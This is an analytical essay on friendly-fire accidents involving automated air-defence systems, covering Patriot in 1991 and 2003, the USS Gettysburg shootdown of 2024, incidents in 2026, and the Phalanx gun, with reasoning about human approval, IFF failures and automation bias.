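Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) reports that the missile destroyed the battery but hurt nobody. This time a person made the false engagement, for much the same reason as the Patriot crew. The pilot seemed to be under attack and had seconds to respond. According to Ding, Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named American Patriots among his main worries in his last e-mail home.

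By then commanders had added a human safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, according to Hawley, they ordered batteries to switch their launchers to standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

On 2 April, White was flying an F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the software already had a track that it would engage, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or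 forgot under pressure. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the missile, which did not exist, and detected White's aircraft instead.

White died even though the Army had responded to the first accident by requiring a human step. The safeguard failed because readying a launcher in automatic mode also gave it permission to fire. Nobody had to look at the particular track and agree to shoot at it, so the director in effect armed the system without realizing it.

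In other accounts, people played a more deliberate part. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes Central Command's findings that one battery mistook the Hornet for a missile and notified the command post, which classified it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. In a third version, from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny".

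Hawley's version is compatible with Central Command's, since Hawley also calls the director's words "tantamount to an order to engage". It is harder to reconcile with CNA's, in which an operator knowingly approved a shot. CNA's version would be stronger evidence for automation bias, while Hawley's would make a confusing control the main fault. In every version, the launch needed some human action, and the person who took it had not established that the missile was real.

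The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Ding explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. Suppose, hypothetically, that each battery reports a false missile once in 1,000 hours. If the errors are independent, both batteries will report one in the same hour only once in a million hours. But if the same interference causes both errors, the second report adds almost no evidence that the missile is real.

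An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the military investigation found soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details. Central Command decided against disciplining anyone.

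### How often was Patriot wrong?

Patriot hit two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, which is the rate a pilot about to fly past a battery would want to know. An operator looking at a target on the screen needs to know how many engagements were false. American batteries carried out 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were false.

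They differ so much because real threats were rare. Write F for the number of friendly sorties, e for the rate of false engagements per sortie, and T for the number of real missiles engaged. Then

false share of engagements = Fe / (Fe + T)

In 2003, Patriot made two errors (Fe = 2) and engaged nine missiles (T = 9), so the false share was 2/11, or about 18%. If Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles and Patriot had engaged all 90 while making the same two errors, the false share would have been 2/92, or about 2%. With no missiles, it would have been 100%. The software's error rate is the same in all three cases. To bring the false share down to 1% against only nine missiles, the designers would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties, about 22 times lower than the rate in Iraq.

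When Patriot fired at what its software had reported as a ballistic missile, the report was wrong once in ten times. Patriot fired only once at a reported anti-radiation missile, and that report was also wrong. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* gives Central Command's list of what Iraq had launched at coalition forces and Kuwait, which has two types of ballistic missile, some rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missiles. If the enemy is not firing anti-radiation missiles, a track that closely matches the profile of one is still almost certainly something else.

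The figure of one in 20,500 is also flawed, because one sortie might pass several batteries and another none. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was around one in a million or lower. The risk also varied widely between flights. If 1% of sorties flew with a broken IFF set, a figure invented for illustration, the Tornado was one loss among 410 such flights.

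Two events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the errors came at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. The rate probably changed over time, too, since commanders revised the procedures after each accident. The count also excludes any false alarms that crews correctly rejected, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share of false alarms the crews caught.

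### The missiles Patriot stopped, and one it missed

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Using data from other sensors and judging conservatively, it counted eight of the nine engagements as successful and the ninth as probably successful. The Iraqi missiles were easier targets than the Scuds of 1991 because they were slower and did not break up in flight. But they had a short range, and the coalition wanted to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads. According to Arms Control Today, Patriot did not engage six other missiles because of where they were predicted to land.

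In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Ding recounts that Army investigators blamed a timing error in the Patriot software. A radar following a fast missile has to predict where it will be a moment later, so a timing error makes the radar look in the wrong place, which an operator's veto could not have fixed. The error grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about it and had already written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

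These deaths allow a rough test of whether a human check on every shot would have been worthwhile in 2003, counting only lives. The two false engagements killed an average of 1.5 people each. Suppose a check would have prevented half of them. If each of the nine ballistic missiles would otherwise have killed 28 people, as the one at Dhahran did, the check is worth having only if it lets through fewer than one real missile in 168. If each would have killed one person, it can let through as many as one in six. Most missiles do far less harm than the one at Dhahran, so the acceptable rate lies somewhere between these two figures, but exactly where is uncertain.

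The case for a check is much stronger for anti-radiation missiles. Iraq apparently fired none, so pausing before engaging a target identified as one would have caused almost no losses in that war and would probably have saved the Tornado. The Army could not be sure of this beforehand, but it could have given crews a different rule for each type of target, based on how likely the threat was and how fast they had to respond.

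### Competing explanations

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and other Army Research Laboratory staff spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

They traced the crews' behaviour to decisions made years earlier. Developers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct this, and the crews' training never covered it. That training consisted largely of what the Army's board called "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley concluded that an automated system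 with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. Better training might not be enough, because human vigilance has limits, which researchers have since tested in experiments.

Two pieces of evidence support this diagnosis. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation read Hawley's 1992 paper afterwards and said it had predicted everything that happened. In 2006, when the Army tested new software meant to fix many of the problems, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews' training had many of the old weaknesses, but the crews also had to cope with dropped tracks and lost network connections, so we can't tell from the test how much of the trouble came from training. Hawley had also held this view for more than a decade before the accidents, and he admits that specialists can predict the kinds of error much better than their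 timing or number.

The Defense Science Board listed poor IFF performance first among the shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Poor IFF explains the loss of the Tornado well, but the loss of the Hornet less well, because a false track has no transponder to reply. At best, a reply from White's Hornet might have prompted someone to recheck the track.

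The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents is more pessimistic. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that their parts interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Hawley thinks the Patriot fratricides qualify. The ghost track fits the theory well. The Tornado shootdown fits less well because testers had already found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, so the fault was foreseeable but ignored.

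Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe studied what they called high-reliability organizations, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier flight decks, which run dangerous operations with few accidents. They credited this success to constant wariness about small errors. Hawley thinks that Patriot units fell well short of this standard. Ding objects that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the software. This objection is convincing for the isolated crew that shot down the Tornado, but less so for the Hornet if Hawley's account is right, because a director who had the batteries' mode in mind would not have ordered the launchers to ready.

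Ding prefers to blame procurement. The Pentagon usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which contractors set the requirements first, then design, build and test the product. Soldiers try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway.

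Ding contrasts Patriot with flight-planning software that an Air Force team called Kessel Run developed with constant feedback from users. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the team fixed an outage within 12 hours. This is weak support for the theory, since the operation lasted only 17 days and planning flights leaves much more room for error than choosing targets. Still, the theory explains better than its rivals why known faults lasted so long. It explains less about the ghost tracks, which Ding accepts would have been hard to discover during development.

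McCarthy's MIT thesis on the Tornado, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), examines the aircraft, batteries and headquarters together. It uses a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats an accident as a failure to enforce safety requirements rather than a chain of broken parts. One requirement is that crews have another way to identify an aircraft if the main one fails. On paper they had two, the Mode 1 codes and the link to headquarters, but both were missing that night. The method is good at finding such gaps, but it finds many and does little to rank them.

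Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different stages of the same failures. The entries below compare them by judging, from the accounts above, which changes would have prevented which losses.

| Change | Tornado, 2003 | Hornet, 2003 | Dhahran, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working IFF on the aircraft | Yes | Doubtful, as a false track cannot reply | No |
| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably | No | No |
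| Direct link to headquarters | Likely to have helped | No, as the units already shared reports | No |
| Separate consent for each target | Doubtful, as the crew believed the label | Probably, if Hawley's account is right | No |
| Prompt delivery of the 1991 patch | No | No | Probably |

No single change would have prevented all three losses. Requiring a person's consent before firing, the remedy that gets the most attention, would probably have prevented only the loss of the Hornet, and even that depends on whose account is correct.

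### Taking away the authority to fire, and giving some back

After the Hornet's loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot then needed specific authorization from an Air Force controller. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles and writes that it in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". The restriction would certainly have prevented more accidents of the same kind, but it could also have let through most of the missiles that Patriot was there to stop. By luck, no more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm.

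The Army later replaced the improvised standby procedure with a control called Weapon Safe. As Hawley explained in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the operator now had to consent explicitly to engaging a particular track. This addressed the confusion Hawley described in the Hornet incident, because readying a launcher no longer gave permission to fire. The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to train crews to question the software's classifications.

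But training time hardly grew. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, J. Michael Gilmore, wrote after a later test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Units bought more training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching methods that Hawley's team considered most important. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

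According to a later Army manual quoted by Brookings, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". They can use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but typically use automatic. Allowing automatic mode makes sense for ballistic missiles, which leave crews little time to respond. But the rule depends on the software classifying the target correctly, so it would not necessarily have protected the Tornado, which the software had labelled an anti-radiation missile.

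It is also unclear how the manual fits with Hawley's 2017 statement that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot. Perhaps a controller authorizes automatic fire in advance for certain threats, which would make the human decision an arming decision again.

In his CNA report, Larry Lewis suggests accepting more risk to an uncrewed system to get a better look at the target. The system can wait to see whether a suspected missile really is one, because only equipment is lost if waiting turns out to be a mistake. The argument is harder to apply to a Patriot battery, which is crewed by soldiers and often protects other people.

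Recent fighting reveals little about how crews use the modes. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the U.S. war against Iran, friendly forces shot down three American F-15E jets over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" without saying whether the missiles came from the ground or from other aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible, so this was probably not a repeat of the Patriot accidents. Central Command also reported in 2026 that defences had intercepted six of seven ballistic missiles that Iran fired towards Kuwait and Bahrain, and that the seventh had missed its target. It did not name Patriot or say how much the operators had left to the software.

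## USS Gettysburg and friendly fire since 2024

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Hawley traced the Patriot accidents largely to how the Army had taught its crews to use the automation. If that is right, a service that trains its people differently should get different results from similar equipment. In November 2024, Kahn and colleagues made this comparison between Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, both of which can run an engagement automatically unless an operator halts it.

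The Army and Navy used the automation differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors helped identify a track, and could do so manually even while the automatic functions were running. The Navy warned them in training manuals that the equipment could fail and that they were responsible for the result. Crews could also choose in advance which automatic doctrines to switch on.

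Kahn and colleagues do not conclude that the Navy ran Aegis more safely than the Army ran Patriot, and they consider neither approach fail-safe. The crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes killed 290 people, while the Patriot errors killed three airmen, but death tolls are a poor measure of safety because an airliner carries far more people than a fighter. A fair comparison would need the number of harmless aircraft that passed each system, which is roughly known for Patriot in 2003 but not for Aegis.

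The comparison does support the narrower expectation that Navy crews will be more willing than Patriot crews to doubt what they see on their screens. A month after the comparison was published, an Aegis crew in the Red Sea shot down one of the Navy's own fighters, partly because the crew did not sufficiently question what their screens showed.

### A certified ship with failing equipment

The cruiser USS Gettysburg belonged to a strike group led by the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The group was in the Red Sea to protect shipping from the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Gettysburg's captain was in charge of the group's air and missile defence. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to be deeply modernized and the most advanced in service. The Navy had certified the ship for deployment.

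In December 2025 the Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the friendly fire to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up, and insisting, when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.

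The crew had little practice with the aircraft they needed to recognize. The Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy had planned a ten-day joint exercise at sea but cut it to two days because it was short of refuelling ships, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported. One strike group official told investigators that the units had simply worked down a list, with no time to repeat anything that went wrong.

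The ship's two main means of recognizing friendly aircraft, Link 16 and Mode 5, were also failing. Link 16 is a radio data network over which aircraft and ships automatically share their positions and identities. Mode 5 is the newest encrypted form of IFF. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the Navy's report, gives an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. In the final five hours, IFF failed and the crew reset it five times. They did not report this to the strike group, although its standing orders called for fully working IFF on every American ship.

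Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the Navy certified the Gettysburg despite a performance it would once have failed, because it had too few cruisers to hold one back. This remains an allegation, since Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote in early 2025, before the investigation came out. But the training time that investigators later documented makes it plausible, and it suggests that certification is an effective safeguard only if the Navy is willing to withhold it.

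### The night of 21 December

The shootdown happened late on 21 December 2024 in Universal Time, which the investigators used, and early on 22 December in the Red Sea. The strike group had just carried out its first attack on Houthi positions. Most of the entries below come from Shukla, but the length of the Link 16 outage comes from Air Force Times.

| Universal Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Fighters take off from the carrier to guard the group |
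| 18:15 | The Gettysburg's crew reports losing Link 16, which stays down until just after 21:00 |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off |
| 18:21 | An E-2D radar plane reports three possible cruise missiles at 175 nautical miles |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons, and the E-2D tracks eight more threats |
| 21:09 | Two ships each fire an SM-2 interceptor at an incoming missile |
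| 21:51 | The last of the strike aircraft are back on the carrier |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two tracks |
| 23:24 or 23:25 | The Gettysburg fires an SM-2 at the leading jet |
| About 40 seconds later | The Gettysburg fires an SM-2 at the trailing jet |

The cruiser's crew did not know the plan well. Members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the air-defence commander's team at the strike briefing. The crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, and these left out the plan for the defending fighters. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him, and he had called his superiors to raise concerns. Later in the night, people on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

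Several aircraft were still in the air, including two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier. As the two jets approached, shifts were changing in the cruiser's combat information center, the control room for its sensors and weapons. The incoming team did not know that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The crew had also shut down part of the main radar to protect a helicopter that was landing on the cruiser around the same time. The E-2D surveillance plane overhead was also having radar trouble. The two jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as unknown contacts.

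According to Shukla's timeline, the captain and two of his officers had between one and two minutes to decide. They mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, announced over the radio that they were engaging, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The leading jet was flying at 2,000 feet and 300 knots, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived.

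The trailing jet was five nautical miles behind. Its pilot lit the afterburners and nearly ejected, but waited a moment and saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the aircraft. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire. The helicopter was flying near the ship during both launches, and nobody had warned its crew.

In these accounts, people, not Aegis, decided to fire each shot from the Gettysburg. Critics of automatic weapons recommend this kind of human control.

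### How a friendly jet became an unknown contact

According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before any missile launch and will not fire at a target that returns a valid Mode 5 reply. Super Hornets carry Mode 5 equipment, so this check should have stopped both shots.

Eyer's explanation is that the ship's command-and-decision software had faults that the Navy had not disclosed to the crew. Three kinds of message sometimes got stuck in it: IFF replies, the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from operators who recognize an aircraft by its radar emissions. One operator had seen a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar coverage. Another recognized the jet's radar but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message never got through. A separate system that pools radar data from several ships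 and aircraft might have identified the jet independently, but it was out of action.

The Navy has not publicly confirmed all of this, but an officer briefing reporters in December 2025 said the problem of connecting IFF with the rest of Aegis "was not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet, which broadly fits Eyer's account. If Eyer is right, a fault in one piece of software could block all three ways of recognizing a friend, so they were much less independent than they looked. Shared interference had similarly undermined the agreement between Patriot batteries in 2003.

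The automatic check also failed dangerously, because it blocked a shot only on receiving a friendly reply and so allowed the shot when the reply went missing. A check that required positive evidence of a threat before firing would have kept the jets safe when it failed, but it would also have blocked shots at some real missiles.

How much the crew should have read into the missing reply depended on how well IFF was working. A cruise missile never replies. Let f be the chance that a friendly jet's reply fails to reach the screen. When a contact gives no reply,

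odds that it is a missile = odds before the query / f

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one missile for every 50 friendly jets among the contacts approaching a carrier in this way. If IFF fails 1% of the time, a contact that doesn't reply has a 67% chance of being a missile. If IFF fails half the time, the chance is about 4%. Counting only lives, with two aviators in the jet and 37 sailors at risk, the number who died on the Stark, a crew should fire when the chance of a missile is above 2/39, or about 5%. It should therefore fire if it believes its IFF is reliable, but hold if it knows that IFF fails half the time.

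The incoming team was in the same position as the crew that trusts its identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The information they most needed was about their own equipment, and it was lost at the change of shift.

The investigators found that people up and down the chain of command had relied too much on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Kahn and colleagues had found the same automation bias in the Army's Patriot crews. The Navy's 1991 manual had warned sailors about faulty IFF, but it also told them to assume an enemy if time was short, and the Gettysburg's crew believed it had little time.

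### The calls to stop

The strike group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts on his own authority unless a superior countermands him. The captain of the Gettysburg was in the loop for each launch, while the admiral and his staff on the carrier were in effect on the loop, able to overrule him. They had very little time to do so, like an operator with a veto over an automatic weapon.

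At 23:25 a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on a track that others had labelled a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who monitored the fight for the admiral, did not order anyone to hold or cease fire. TWZ writes that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard. By Eyer's account, at least one person on the carrier had said over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough to get the message through. An officer on the Vincennes had likewise suggested once that his ship's target might be an airliner.

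*Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (Task & Purpose, 2025) reports that investigators concluded the admiral should have stopped the shot at the trailing jet, and that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The conclusion about the admiral is demanding because the launches were about 40 seconds apart, and in that time someone on the carrier had to understand what had happened, decide, reach the right people by radio and be believed. A delay of five minutes is hard to defend, but even an order after one minute would have come too late to stop the second launch.

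The finding about time is more convincing when applied to the hours before the shootdown. The crew could have reported the IFF failures, and the air wing could have made sure the cruiser had a list of the aircraft still due back. Either step would have given the captain better information without using any of the two minutes he had to decide.

### The verdict on the captain and the repairs

The Navy's investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team had failed to help him when he lost track of the situation. Fatigue may also have contributed.

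The 2025 report judged Hodges more harshly than the Navy judged the captain of the Vincennes, whose superiors defended his decision as reasonable given what he had heard. This is partly because the report held Hodges responsible for the quality of his information as well as his response to it, since he could have learned about the faulty equipment and the gaps in training and allowed for them. This standard is better for preventing accidents, because a captain has weeks to find out that his IFF is unreliable but only a minute or two to judge a contact.

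Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him. The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not show whether the Navy fired him. Navy officials say they took action against those involved but will not give details. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the strike group.

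Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. More than 30 of its surface ships had taken part in the fighting, so many crews had faced attack with software that might hide a friendly aircraft. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but this is hard to reconcile with the malfunctions the same article lists, or with the repairs.

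According to Shukla, the strike group also flew much less afterwards, and the Navy tightened its air-defence procedures. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose identification systems and data links all work, and that commanders should take back some control when they know these are failing. This suggestion makes working IFF a condition for full delegation, and it would apply equally to a machine with authority to fire. It would have helped in this case only if the cruiser's crew had reported the failures.

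### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Two incidents in the U.S. war against Iran seem to have involved less automation than the Gettysburg incident, though public findings on both are still limited. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced an investigation on the day three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Congressional Research Service data listed all three losses as friendly fire, which confirms the type of loss but not who fired or why.

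The theory that a piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible dates from the first days after the incident and rests on unnamed sources. A former U.S. fighter pilot indirectly supported it in Air & Space Forces Magazine, inferring from the survival of all six crew members that the missiles had come from behind and were probably heat-seeking, with small warheads. A fighter crew should query an unknown aircraft by IFF and, if no friendly reply comes, identify it by eye, and an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. It is unclear whether the jets had their IFF switched on. The Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

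If the theory is right, a pilot could have looked at the target directly, instead of using a console symbol, and still fired at three friendly jets. This would be stronger evidence against relying on human approval than the Gettysburg case, where people worked from a faulty display. But it would be unwise to conclude much from it until investigators publish what the pilot saw and heard.

Even less is known about the American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes Central Command as saying that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", and Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) also reports friendly fire. Central Command's wording does not establish whether someone misread a display, received a wrong instruction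 or trusted a wrong label from software, or whether the other aircraft had a pilot on board. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the war, the F-16 and the three over Kuwait.

### The errors that people stopped

The Gettysburg case is good evidence that having a person approve each shot does not prevent fratricide when that person's information is wrong. The captain approved two launches, both at friendly aircraft. An approval step adds protection only if the approver has a source of information that the fault has not affected, such as voice reports from the carrier's approach controllers.

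The incident does not show that human approval is useless or that Aegis would have done better alone. An automatic rule using the same faulty data might have fired at the third jet too. The crew targeted that jet but did not fire. People may have caught the error, but it could also have been luck or a late order to stop.

Friendly fire becomes public when a ship launches a missile. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American MQ-9 drone by mistake, and the missiles failed to reach it only because the ship's radar system malfunctioned, according to Business Insider. The incident became known even though it did no damage. When an officer rechecks a contact and cancels the engagement, there is probably no investigation or news report.

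As with Patriot in 2003, it is impossible to calculate a catch rate without knowing how often crews stopped themselves from firing. If crews in the Red Sea came close to firing at friendly aircraft 40 times and stopped themselves 38 times, their catch rate would be 95%. If they came close only twice and fired both times, it would be zero. In both cases the public would learn of two false engagements.

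The share of engagements that were false is also a poor measure for comparing the Navy with the Army. Investigators counted more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023. If ships had answered each attempt with one engagement, the Gettysburg's two false engagements would be about 1% of the total, compared with 18% for the American Patriot batteries in 2003. But the number of engagements is a guess, and the Navy faced far more real threats, which alone lowers the false share.

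If newer ships log which buttons their operators press, as the Vincennes did, Navy analysts could count the engagements that crews began and then cancelled, and check what each contact turned out to be.

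## Last-second defences and the rules that let them fire

The captain of the Gettysburg had a minute or two to judge a contact. Once a missile gets past a ship's outer defences, the crew has only seconds, and waiting for a person to approve the shot could use up most of them. This is the strongest argument for letting a machine fire on its own, and the U.S. Navy accepted that argument decades ago when it adopted the Phalanx gun.

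### How Phalanx decides to fire

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun on a single mount with its own radars and computer, so it doesn't depend on the rest of the ship. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it automatically engages missiles and fast, low-flying aircraft that have penetrated the main defences, and it has a manual override.

A search radar first measures the range, bearing, speed and heading of everything nearby. The computer then checks whether each contact is getting closer, whether it could still manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within limits. A second radar tracks any contact that meets these criteria. Depending on the mode, the system then fires by itself or recommends firing and waits for the operator. During the burst, the radar follows both the target and the outgoing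 rounds, and the computer shifts the aim to close the gap between them. The Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the last two steps, kill assessment and cease-fire, as automatic too.

The U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) calls Phalanx the only deployed weapon of its kind that performs all these steps itself, though the Dutch Goalkeeper gun seems to do much the same.

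None of the tests distinguishes friend from enemy. Phalanx does not use IFF, so a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship could pass all of them. Friendly aircraft are safe only if people keep them away from the gun or keep the gun out of automatic mode.

### Five seconds

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, where the horizon hides it until it is close. At 300 metres a second, it takes five seconds to hit the ship from 1,500 metres away, which is about the limit of the gun's effective range.

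The gun can't use all five seconds, because wreckage from a missile destroyed too close to the ship can still hit it. In a 1983 exercise, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Antrim shot down a target drone at close range. The wreckage bounced off the sea and struck the ship, starting a fire that killed a civilian instructor.

Suppose the gun has to destroy the missile before it comes within 500 metres. The missile reaches that distance after 3.3 seconds, and the last useful round has to leave the gun almost half a second earlier. That leaves about 2.9 seconds of useful fire, or roughly 216 rounds at the U.S. Navy's figure of 4,500 a minute. If a person takes two of those seconds to approve the shot, the gun has time for about 66 rounds.

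To see how the pause affects the odds, suppose each round has an independent 1% chance of destroying the missile, a figure invented for illustration. The full burst then succeeds 89% of the time and the shortened one 48%. Real rounds are not independent, since bad aim affects many of them at once. A short burst may do even worse than this, because the computer has less time to correct the aim.

The pause therefore adds about 40 percentage points of review loss. Assume that a mistaken engagement kills two people in an aircraft and that a missile hit kills 37 on the ship, the number who died on the Stark. Counting only lives, even a perfect check, one that catches every false engagement, is worth having only if fewer than about 12% of the gun's alarms are real. The share is probably much higher during a missile attack, but it is close to zero on a quiet passage near an airport, where the gun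 should wait for a person.

This is a good argument for automatic fire at some times and against it at most others. Someone has to judge when to enable it, and can wrongly leave it on or off. The Stark's Phalanx was in standby when Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987.

The calculation also assumes that the operator starts thinking only when the missile comes into range. If the radar detects the missile at 5 kilometres, almost 12 seconds pass before it reaches 1,500 metres, and a ready operator could decide in that time without delaying the gun. So the case for automatic fire is strongest when the warning is very short or several missiles arrive together.

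### USS Gravely, January 2024

On 30 January 2024, the Houthis fired a cruise missile into the Red Sea. Bertrand (2024), in *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, cites four U.S. officials who said that it came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. If a missile travels at 300 metres a second, a crew has 43 seconds to respond when it is eight miles away, and between five and six seconds when it is one mile away. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, reported that this was the first use of Phalanx in the conflict.

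Why the missile got so close is still unclear. According to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defence official confirmed to the Navy Times that the ship had used Phalanx but would not say why it needed to. The official denied that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* called the event "very unsettling", since the ship's longer-range weapons should have stopped the missile first.

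The interception shows that the gun can stop a real missile in combat, but a single success is weak evidence of how often it would do so. These details also don't establish whether the gun fired by itself or a sailor approved the burst.

### The accidents

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles at the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It targeted the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri, two to three miles away, without killing anyone.

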